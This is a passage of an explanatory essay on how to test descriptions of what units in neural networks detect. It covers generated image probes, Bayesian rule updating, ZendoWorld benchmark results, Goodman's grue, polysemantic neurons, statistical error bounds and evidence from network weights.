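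In 18 90-minute sessions, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores 10.5% higher than classifiers that worked without examples. They scored 7.5% higher than a method that divides up the concept automatically, and over 3% higher than classifiers from sessions in which participants refined their definitions by hand. Participants said they understood their own concepts more clearly afterwards.

Wang and colleagues warn that a language model asked to suggest borderline cases may overlook a person's particular preferences, or describe things that don't exist or images that a search can't find. Their system therefore retrieves 50 to 100 images for each suggestion and groups them by appearance. It favours groups that have produced useful answers before, but still tries the others occasionally.

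A text-to-image model would help supply images that a search can't find, such as the same salad with one, two and three spoonfuls of sauce, but it wouldn't help with the overlooked preferences.

The person's concept may also change during the test. Wang and colleagues note that even experts give inconsistent labels as they see more examples. A tester can check for this by showing a few of the early pictures again at the end. If the woman with the leashed dogs now rejects a picture she accepted at the start, her concept has changed, and no single description will fit all her answers.

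*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses an image generator and information theory to choose questions that help it find out which picture a person wants. It took fewer rounds than ordinary prompting to produce images close to the target. But identifying the picture of a dog that someone wants doesn't show which other pictures they would count as examples of the same concept.

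### Abstract rules as realistic pictures

Everyday concepts such as "dog on a leash" are fairly easy to put into a prompt for an image generator, but abstract rules are harder. For example, "arrows pointing in different directions" doesn't specify what the arrows are or where they appear, and the prompt needs to include both.

Pawlonka and colleagues started from the 60 problems in Bongard-RWR, which already showed abstract rules with real images. They made new pictures in four steps:

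1. A vision-language model, Pixtral-12B, described each image in a way that brought out the rule. It also listed what to avoid, so that the generator wouldn't draw the opposite rule.
2. A language model turned each description into 15 new ones that followed the same rule.
3. FLUX.1-dev drew a picture from each new description.
4. A person looked at every picture and discarded any that failed to show the rule or contained something from the opposite side.

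Each problem has seven images per side, including one for testing, so this makes 210 candidate pictures per problem and 12,600 for all 60. The final collection uses 4,157 different pictures. A later step that selected varied pictures also left out some good ones, so the difference doesn't measure how many candidates were rejected as bad.

Six of the 60 problems were dropped because the generator didn't produce enough correct pictures. For example, it couldn't reliably draw a figure containing a second figure that contains a third. A tester with such a rule would have to draw the probes by hand or with a graphics program.

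The generated images that passed a person's check seem to work about as well as real ones. When Pawlonka and colleagues gave models more rules to choose from, accuracy fell in a similar way for real and generated images. This supports using generated images that a person has checked, but it is little evidence about unchecked ones.

Even correct pictures can share an accidental feature. If every picture for "vertical" shows a tree, "nature" and "green" fit them too. Pawlonka and colleagues made a second version of the collection with more varied pictures in each problem, so that "vertical" might appear as a tree, a building and a standing person. InternVL2.5 sorted new images from written captions with 67% accuracy on this version and 57% on the main one. The second version reuses a smaller stock of 1,503 pictures, so variety isn't the only difference, but the result fits the idea that varied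 examples help rule out other concepts.

### Keeping a weighted pool of rules

A tester who shows many probes needs to update the pool of rules after each answer. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* does this with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents uncertainty as a small sample of possible rules. Each rule has a weight that approximates its probability, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each answer.

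The rules can be strict or fuzzy. Under a fuzzy rule, a scene that fits gets a "yes" with probability δ, and one that doesn't gets a "no" with probability ε. Piriyakulkij and colleagues average over plausible values of δ and ε, but the step is easier to follow with fixed values. Suppose δ is 0.90, ε is 0.95, and the person says "no" to a loose dog.

| Rule | Weight before | Chance of "no" | Weight after |
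|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "dog on a leash" | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "leash" | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| "dog on a leash, or trumpet" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Changing the weights can't add a missing rule, so a language model also rewrites the rules that fit the answers worst. It might turn "dog" into "animal on a leash". The program scores the new rule on all the answers so far and divides the score by the probability that the language model would propose that rule. Without that division, a rule could gain weight just because the model proposes it often.

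The program then draws a new pool from the old one, picking each rule with probability proportional to its weight. A rule with a high weight may appear several times, and one with a low weight may disappear. With 25 independent draws, the trumpet rule has about a two in three chance of disappearing, after which it can return only if the language model generates it again. The program uses the new pool to choose the next experiment by expected information gain.

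Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on written descriptions of block scenes. Each player ran seven experiments and then judged eight new scenes.

| Player | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
| People, from an earlier study | 5.26 |
| Method with fuzzy rules | 5.35 |
| Method with strict rules | 6.55 |

The strict version did best, as expected in a game whose hidden rules have no exceptions. But the fuzzy version was much closer to how people played, accounting for 57% of the variation in their accuracy across rules and types of scene, compared with 10% for the strict version. People may treat a rule as a tendency even when it has no exceptions, so a tester who asks a person about a concept shouldn't discard a description after one unexpected answer.

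A learner can score well on eight new scenes without having learned the correct rule. If the concept is "dog on a leash" and the learner uses "dog", it will be wrong only about photographs of loose dogs. With the proportions assumed earlier, those are 0.7% of random photographs, so its accuracy would be 99.3%.

### ZendoWorld

*Playing ZendoWorld* uses pictures to test whether players can find the rule itself. The player writes a specification, such as a red block standing upright with a blue wedge touching it, and the graphics program Blender renders exactly that, without a text-to-image model. This avoids image generators' errors, so the results don't show how well a player would cope with them.

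A game goes like this:

1. The player sees one scene that follows the hidden rule and one that doesn't.
2. The player designs a scene of one to seven pieces and predicts whether it follows the rule.
3. The game gives the answer. If the prediction was right, the player may guess the rule.
4. After a wrong guess, the game shows a counterexample, drawn at random from the scenes on which the guess and the rule disagree.

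The player wins by stating a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one before the number of labelled scenes passes 30. The 22 rules range from "at least 3 blue pieces" to "an even number of red pieces pointing at flat pieces".

Four programs played every game five times. The oracle has the vocabulary of nearly all the rules and a vision model trained on these scenes. It looks for rules that fit the answers so far, then designs a scene that fits only one of its two best candidates. The VLM agent is the vision-language model GPT-5-mini, given the pictures and a prompt. The program-synthesis agent uses the same model to name the shapes, properties and relations in the pictures, then searches for a rule built from those names. The Bayesian agent adapts Piriyakulkij and colleagues' method to work with images.

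| Player | Games won | Average turns when it won | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.5% | 5.2 | 68.2% |
| VLM agent | 44.5% | 8.1 | 56.7% |
| Program-synthesis agent | 18.2% | 10.1 | 66.6% |
| Bayesian agent | 13.6% | 8.0 | 75.2% |
| People (six of the games) | 73.3% | 8.0 | 53.9% |

The figure for people covers only six games, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. On those six, the VLM agent won 40%, the Bayesian agent 13% and the program-synthesis agent none. The oracle won 83%, since it failed every time on the one rule outside its vocabulary. The human sample was small, with 19 participants from one institution and ten attempts at each game.

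The VLM agent won 67.5% of games with simple counting rules, such as "at least 3 yellow blocks". It won 37% of games with rules about odd and even numbers or comparisons, and 30% of games with rules that involved spatial relations or combined several conditions. The Bayesian agent won only games with simple counting rules.

Part of the difficulty was recognizing what was in the pictures. When the programs received exact written descriptions of the scenes instead, the VLM agent won 57.6% of games, the program-synthesis agent 48.5% and the Bayesian agent 24.2%. Even then, all three won far fewer games than the oracle.

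Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better.

| Model | VLM agent, games won | Program-synthesis agent, games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.5% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.5% | 31.8% |

All of these percentages except GPT-5-mini's match whole numbers of wins out of 22, which suggests one attempt at each game. If so, Gemini won ten games as a VLM agent and Claude won four, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The choice of model mattered less for the program-synthesis agent, probably because a separate search does most of its reasoning.

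### Good predictions and poor experiments

The Bayesian agent made the most correct predictions but won the fewest games. One reason is that a wrong rule can predict most answers correctly. Another is that players predict the answers for scenes they designed, and the answers for uninformative scenes are easy to predict.

Suppose a player's rules give an accurate probability q that the next scene will get a "yes". The most informative scene has a q of one half, but the player can then predict the answer only half of the time. If q is 0.9, the player will be right 90% of the time but can expect only 0.47 bits of information. The people's low score of 53.9% may therefore partly reflect their choice of informative scenes.

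*Playing ZendoWorld* also directly measures how informative each proposed scene is. A program finds up to 20 rules that fit all the earlier answers and calculates how evenly the scene divides them. This part of the study used written scenes, so misread pictures can't explain the results. After about ten examples, the scenes proposed by the VLM agent and the Bayesian agent had an expected information gain close to zero, because nearly all the remaining rules predicted the same answer for each scene.

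The oracle's scenes had the highest expected gain. A version of the oracle that proposed random scenes came second, ahead of every agent that relied on a language model. The VLM agent tended to propose scenes similar to those it had already seen, and the surviving rules already fit those scenes. The Bayesian agent picked the best of ten candidate scenes using its own pool of rules. If all the rules in that pool are wrong, a scene that separates them may not separate the rules that are still possible. Random scenes avoid both problems because they vary widely and don't depend on the pool.

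Random scenes also test the game's rules better than random photographs test "dog on a leash." For example, about half of all random block scenes have an odd number of pieces, so a rule that requires an odd number fits about half of them.

Counterexamples sometimes led players away from the rule. In a game with the rule "at least 3 red pieces and exactly 1 pyramid", both a person and the VLM agent had an almost correct rule by their seventh guess. The counterexamples that followed led both to change too much, which made their guesses less accurate. A tester can guard against this by keeping the old description in the pool and trying small changes to it first.

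## Whether image tests can exclude gerrymandered descriptions

In ZendoWorld, a program could check whether a player's guess was equivalent to the hidden rule, because the designers had written the rule down. Nobody has written down the rule for a unit in a trained network. A tester has only the unit's responses to a limited number of probes, and a short argument shows that these can never single out one description:

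1. A tester can show a unit only a finite number of probes.
2. Let d be a description that fits every response, and let x be an image that the tester has not shown. Define a rival, d′, that agrees with d about every image except x, where it predicts the opposite.
3. The rival makes the same prediction as d for every probe, so it also fits every response.
4. The two disagree about x, so they can't both be correct.
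5. The responses therefore don't show that d is correct. If the tester is right to prefer d, the reason must lie elsewhere.

Showing the unit x would decide between those two descriptions, but the tester could then build another rival description around another untested image. The tester would not run out of images. A network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

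The argument doesn't make d′ likely, but the responses can't provide evidence against it, so any preference for d has to come from the prior. It also doesn't matter much if d is wrong about a single image. The more serious rivals differ from d on many images, or on important ones.

Nobody would give the description "dog on a leash, except in this one picture", but excluding it on those grounds requires a reason to think that the descriptions people would give are more likely to be right. Philosophers have proposed entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity as reasons.

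### Grue and entrenchment

Nelson Goodman posed the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the colour of emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

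Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and could object to "green" for the same reason.

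For a unit, the version with a date is easy to exclude, because a network with fixed weights receives only pixels and returns the same number for the same image in any year. The division between examined and unexamined cases, which d′ depends on, is harder to exclude.

Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched. People have used it in many predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so when the two conflict, he projects "green" onto new cases. Entrenchment favours "dog on a leash" over the trumpet rival. It can't decide between "dog" and "leash", since both are ordinary words with long histories, but a probe can separate them.

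Entrenchment is a good reason to exclude gerrymandered descriptions when the concept belongs to a person. If a woman picks five photographs of leashed dogs, she almost certainly has in mind something that other English speakers have talked about. Entrenchment is a weaker reason when the concept belongs to a unit, because people have used "dog on a leash" to make predictions about animals, not units. People have been making predictions about units for much less time, and Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4's descriptions showed that the results so far are not reassuring.

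### Natural properties

David Lewis attributed the difference to the world rather than to people's habits. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that any collection of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. But only a few properties are natural, meaning that the things sharing them really resemble one another. For example, leashed dogs resemble each other more than they resemble trumpets. On this view, "green" is better than "grue" even in a community that has always said "grue".

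This helps with a unit only if something makes networks favour natural properties. Training may do so, since a feature that recurs across many images is more useful to a network than an arbitrary one. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained networks and matched two units if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation between their activations. Untrained networks produced very few matches. Among trained networks, the matched units in larger networks were more selective, and more of them responded to a single coherent concept.

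But as networks grew, the shared units also became a smaller fraction of all units, and the remaining units were less selective. The number of shared units rose with roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the number of neurons. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared units.

A tester could look for a unit's counterpart in a second network and give "or trumpet" a higher prior if there isn't one. This is a rough guide at best, because two networks may share a quirk from learning on similar photographs, and two units can agree on all the images used to match them but disagree on others.

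### Simplicity

The last reason is that "dog on a leash" is shorter than "dog on a leash, or trumpet". But Goodman's point about "grue" applies here too, because how simple a description is depends on the vocabulary. If a language had one word, "trog", for leashed dogs and trumpets, its speakers would need a longer phrase for a leashed dog, "a trog that isn't a trumpet". A description that is short in English therefore isn't necessarily simple in terms of the features a network's units represent.

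Simplicity is a reason to doubt any particular long description, but there are so many of them that the chance that one is correct may still be high. That chance depends on how often units respond to unrelated things.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle feature, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Olah and colleagues think polysemantic neurons arise because a network has more features to represent than neurons,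 so it spreads features across several neurons that also serve other purposes.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) estimated how common polysemantic neurons are. They extended Network Dissection's labels from single concepts to formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, and searched for the formula that best matched where each neuron was active. They then manually inspected 128 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier.

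| What the neuron detects | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| One visual feature found in things with unrelated names | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| A narrower version of a named concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | |

The second row shows why descriptions shouldn't be judged by how they sound. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks as gerrymandered as Goodman's examples, but Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. The formula was clumsy because their annotated images had no label for rails. A tester could check this with images of a garden fence, which has vertical rails but isn't in the formula, and a cradle with solid sides, which is in the formula but has no rails.

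The last row makes up 31% of the sample. That figure comes from one layer of one network and depends on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as unrelated. The formulas were also far from complete. Their average overlap with the neurons' active regions (IoU) rose from 0.059 with one concept to only 0.099 with ten.

Still, 31% is a better starting point than a guess. Suppose a tester uses it as the probability that a unit for leashed dogs also responds to one unrelated thing, and divides it evenly among the roughly 1,200 concepts in Network Dissection's vocabulary. "Dog on a leash, or trumpet" then gets less than 0.03%, so testing a trumpet image has almost no expected information gain. But "dog on a leash, or something else" gets 31%, which is too high to dismiss the whole family of disjunctions for lack of simplicity, even though that is a good reason to dismiss the trumpet.

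### The best formula for the images at hand

A more thorough search might find better formulas than the beam search Mu and Andreas used, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the ten best at each step. Beam search can miss a good formula whose first two concepts score badly by themselves. But checking every formula is impractical, because 1,198 concepts and three connectives give about 15 billion formulas of three concepts.

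*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds the best formula in the whole space without checking most of the formulas. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest overlap that any extension of it could reach. If another formula is certain to do better, the algorithm discards the partial formula and all its extensions. On the most complex set of annotations, this took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

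The table compares the two searches. The last two columns cover only the units for which they gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Average overlap, beam search | Average overlap, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The guarantee covers only a fixed set of annotated photographs. In one of the paper's examples, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for a unit, and the new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same overlap. They differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which no picture in the dataset shows. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because the first excludes this untested case. But the second includes it, also without a test. An image generator could draw a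 ball pit in a dining room to test which formula is right.

Ties like this made up 27% of the differences for DenseNet161 and affected about one in ten of its units. They were much rarer in the other two networks.

### Several descriptions for one unit

A tester can also allow for a second disjunct by asking for several descriptions from the start. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* does this for units in language models. For each unit, it takes 1,000 text excerpts spread over the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. If the unit responds to only one thing, the five descriptions should be very similar.

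For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives only one. But picking the best of five raises the score by itself. When the researchers gave units descriptions that belonged to other units, the best of five still averaged 0.65, slightly above the older method's score for real descriptions. The average over all five real descriptions was also 0.65. The fairest evidence for the method is therefore the substantial gap between the best of five real descriptions (0.85) and the best of five from other units (0.65).

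The paper acknowledges that its descriptions depend on the text collection and may miss rare patterns. The same would be true for images. A group of exemplars can't include a trumpet if no photograph in the collection shows one.

### Why a search stops at the first disjunct

Generated images remove that limit, but only if the search continues long enough to need them. Li and colleagues tested this with SAIA, the agent that checks its own descriptions against near misses. They built ten extra classifiers, each sensitive to two attributes. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, such as a bench detector that required the bench to be wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a high score when either was present. The table shows how many attributes SAIA found in each group, compared with a MAIA-style agent that lacked the check.

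| Classifiers | Agent | Neither found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed (AND) | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| | MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| | MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |

SAIA therefore found both attributes in four of the five AND classifiers and one of the five OR classifiers. If the two kinds were equally hard, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 10% of the time in groups this small. But there is good reason to expect such a gap.

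In the bench detector example, suppose that SAIA's first description is "wooden benches". SAIA tests it by generating images of ten wooden benches and ten benches of other materials. Suppose also that a bench scores 0.9 if it satisfies the detector and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that two of the wooden benches and one of the others happen to be on a beach.

| Detector | Average, wooden benches | Average, other benches | Difference |
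|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden AND on a beach | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Wooden OR on a beach | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Most of the wooden benches score low on the AND detector, so the description fails and SAIA looks for what is missing. With the OR detector, the description passes easily and SAIA stops, because the one counterexample, a metal bench on a beach, has little effect on the average. A description that leaves out part of an AND is too broad, which positive tests can reveal, but one that leaves out part of an OR is too narrow, and revealing that takes a negative test.

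Li and colleagues suggest early stopping as the likely cause, but it can't be the only one, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five OR classifiers. For the bench detector, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Single edits don't help with a wooden bench on a beach because either attribute is enough to keep the score high, as with the dog that wore both a leash and a collar.

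The obvious remedy is to set aside whatever the first description explains and search again. If a unit responds to leashed dogs and a little less to trumpets, removing every photograph of a leashed dog from the ranking brings the trumpets to the top. Li and colleagues propose a similar branching search that forces the agent to keep looking after its first success. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that formulas usually cover only a unit's highest activations, and they look for separate formulas in several ranges of activation.

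### What random probes add

All of these methods look for particular rivals. Random probes can limit how wrong a description is without anybody having to name the rival. The tester first fixes the description d and a way of drawing probes, for example a program that fills prompts with random objects, places and styles. Let ε be the share of such probes on which d and the unit disagree. The chance that n independent probes show no disagreement is

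(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side equals 5% when εn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If ε were larger than 3/n, a perfect run would therefore happen less than one time in 20. After a perfect run, the tester can say with 95% confidence that

ε ≤ 3/n

With no disagreements, the limit is 1% for 300 probes and 0.1% for 3,000. One disagreement in n probes raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

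The correct description, however gerrymandered, can therefore differ from d on at most 1% of the probes that the program would draw. The tests don't exclude d′, the rival from the opening argument, but d′ differs from d on just one image, so d would still be an excellent description if d′ were correct.

The limit depends heavily on how the tester draws the probes. If one probe in 10,000 shows a trumpet, "dog on a leash" and "dog on a leash, or trumpet" can differ only on the probes that show one. A run of 300 probes would include a trumpet about 3% of the time, and the tester would need about 30,000 probes for a 95% chance of including one.

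A 1% limit on disagreements is too loose for a rare feature. If 0.3% of photographs show leashed dogs, a unit could fire for all of those and for three times as many photographs of other things, and still disagree with the description "leashed dog" on less than 1% of photographs. Random photographs are therefore a poor choice of test images. Random combinations of the things in the exemplars are better, with separate limits for images that fit the description and images that don't. If 300 images of each kind produce no disagreements, the unit fails to fire for at most 1% of images that fit and fires for at most 1% of images that don't. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

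### Correcting for many descriptions

The calculation assumes that the tester chose d before seeing the responses. If the tester instead compares K descriptions on the same probes and keeps one that fits them all, a bad description has K chances to get lucky. The chance that at least one description with an error above ε fits all n probes is at most K × e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives

ε ≤ (ln K + 3)/n

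| Descriptions compared (K) | Limit with 300 probes | Probes needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 990 |
| 15 billion | 8.8% | 2,640 |

The number of probes needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of K. Even a search through every three-concept formula needs fewer than nine times as many probes. But K must count every description the tester might have picked, not just those the tester wrote down. Testing the chosen description on 300 fresh probes brings K back to 1.

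The formula also gives a better reason than the one above to prefer short descriptions. There are fewer of them, so one that fits 300 random probes is less likely to have done so by luck, even if short descriptions are no more likely to be true. The argument works in any vocabulary, even one that includes "trog", as long as the tester fixes the vocabulary before reading the responses. It fails if the tester may choose any extension. With N possible images there are 2ᴺ extensions, so ln K is about 0.69N, and the limit stays above 100% until the number of probes reaches about 0.69N.

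*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) develops this kind of guarantee for labelling methods. It treats finding a description as the inverse of learning, because the unit is fixed and the researcher searches for a concept that matches it. Its limit on the error holds for any set of concepts but does not account for how they are related, which the paper lists as a weakness. For example, "dog" and "dog on a leash" are wrong about many of the same images, so counting them as two separate chances of a lucky match is too cautious. The paper also gives a procedure that returns a set of candidate concepts with a stated level of confidence, which shows the uncertainty that a single label would hide when several fit about equally well.

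### Four kinds of alternative

Which tests are worth running depends on where a rival disagrees with the leading description.

| Kind of rival | Example | What can separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Differs on images that a tester can name | "Dog on a leash" and "dog on a leash, or trumpet" | One trumpet |
| Differs only on rare images that nobody would think of | "Dog on a leash" and "dog on a leash, or one particular pattern of 100 squares" | In practice, luck or evidence from inside the network |
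| Applies to the same things in nature | "Horned antelope" and "any animal with antelope horns" | A synthetic image |
| Applies to exactly the same images | "Dog on a leash" and "dog on a lead" | No image |

Image generators are most useful for the first and third kinds. The only difficulty with the first kind is thinking of the trumpet, and searching again after each success helps.

Testers can't try every pattern for the second kind, because a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Random probes show that such a pattern is rare among the images the generator makes. That is enough to predict how the unit will usually behave, but not if somebody may have planted the pattern on purpose, because that person would choose one that testers are unlikely to draw.

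No number of photographs can exclude the third kind. Rott Shaham and colleagues' picture of a horse with antelope horns distinguishes the two descriptions in the table. If the unit fires for it, "horned antelope" is wrong as a description of the unit's response to all images, although it remains accurate for every photograph of a real animal. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on which images the description is supposed to cover.

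The fourth kind includes plain synonyms, which are harmless, but also different accounts of how a unit works. For example, a unit might combine the outputs of an earlier dog unit and an earlier leash unit, or it might match the whole outline of a leashed dog. If both mechanisms would give the same response to every possible image, "dog on a leash" is equally correct for both, but someone who wants to know what the network is doing would still care which one it uses.

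### Evidence from inside the network

Nobody can look up the colour of Goodman's unexamined emeralds. In contrast, a network's weights are all available and already determine its response to every image. We lack a short, true summary of those weights.

Olah and colleagues show how to use the weights in their study of units that detect curves. They give seven arguments that the units really do detect curves. Four use images, including photographs that activate the units, artificial curves, and photographs that they rotated until one unit stopped firing and its neighbour started. The other three use the network's connections:

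- The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector are strongly positive at points arranged along the curve.
- In the next layer, the units that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things made of curves.
- When the researchers set weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original.

This kind of evidence can distinguish between the two accounts of the leash unit. The tester sets the earlier leash unit to zero while the network processes a picture of a leashed dog. The later unit should stop firing if it combines the leash unit's signal with one from a dog unit, but keep firing if it matches the whole outline without using the leash unit. No image can replace this test if every picture of a leashed dog activates the earlier leash unit.

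The weights can also turn a rival description of the second kind into one of the first. If the unit for leashed dogs has a strong positive weight from an earlier unit that responds to polished brass, the tester has a reason to generate an image of a trumpet.

In principle, the weights could even exclude every unnamed rival. In InceptionV1, each unit adds up the activations aᵢ of units in the previous layer, multiplied by weights wᵢ, and returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let b be the constant that the unit adds to the sum, η its firing threshold (zero or higher), and Mᵢ the highest activation that earlier unit i can reach on any image. Take all the earlier units that have nothing to do with dogs or leashes, and add up only those with positive weights. If

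b + Σ wᵢMᵢ ≤ η

then no image can make the unit fire unless at least one of the dog or leash units is active. That would cover all the images at once, which no number of probes can do.

In practice, the many small weights can keep the inequality from ruling out other causes of firing. For example, 500 unrelated inputs with weights of 0.01 and a maximum activation of 2 could add up to 10, which exceeds a threshold of 4 when b is zero. They may never all be active together, but the inequality doesn't show that. Olah and colleagues had the same problem with curve detectors. They saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the weights, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they accept that the units may occasionally fire for something else.

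The proof would also depend on having described the earlier units correctly. If the "leash" unit in the previous layer also fires for trumpets, the inequality can hold even though the later unit fires for a trumpet. The tester then has to check the earlier unit too, either with more images or by going back another layer, and so on until the inputs are pixels.
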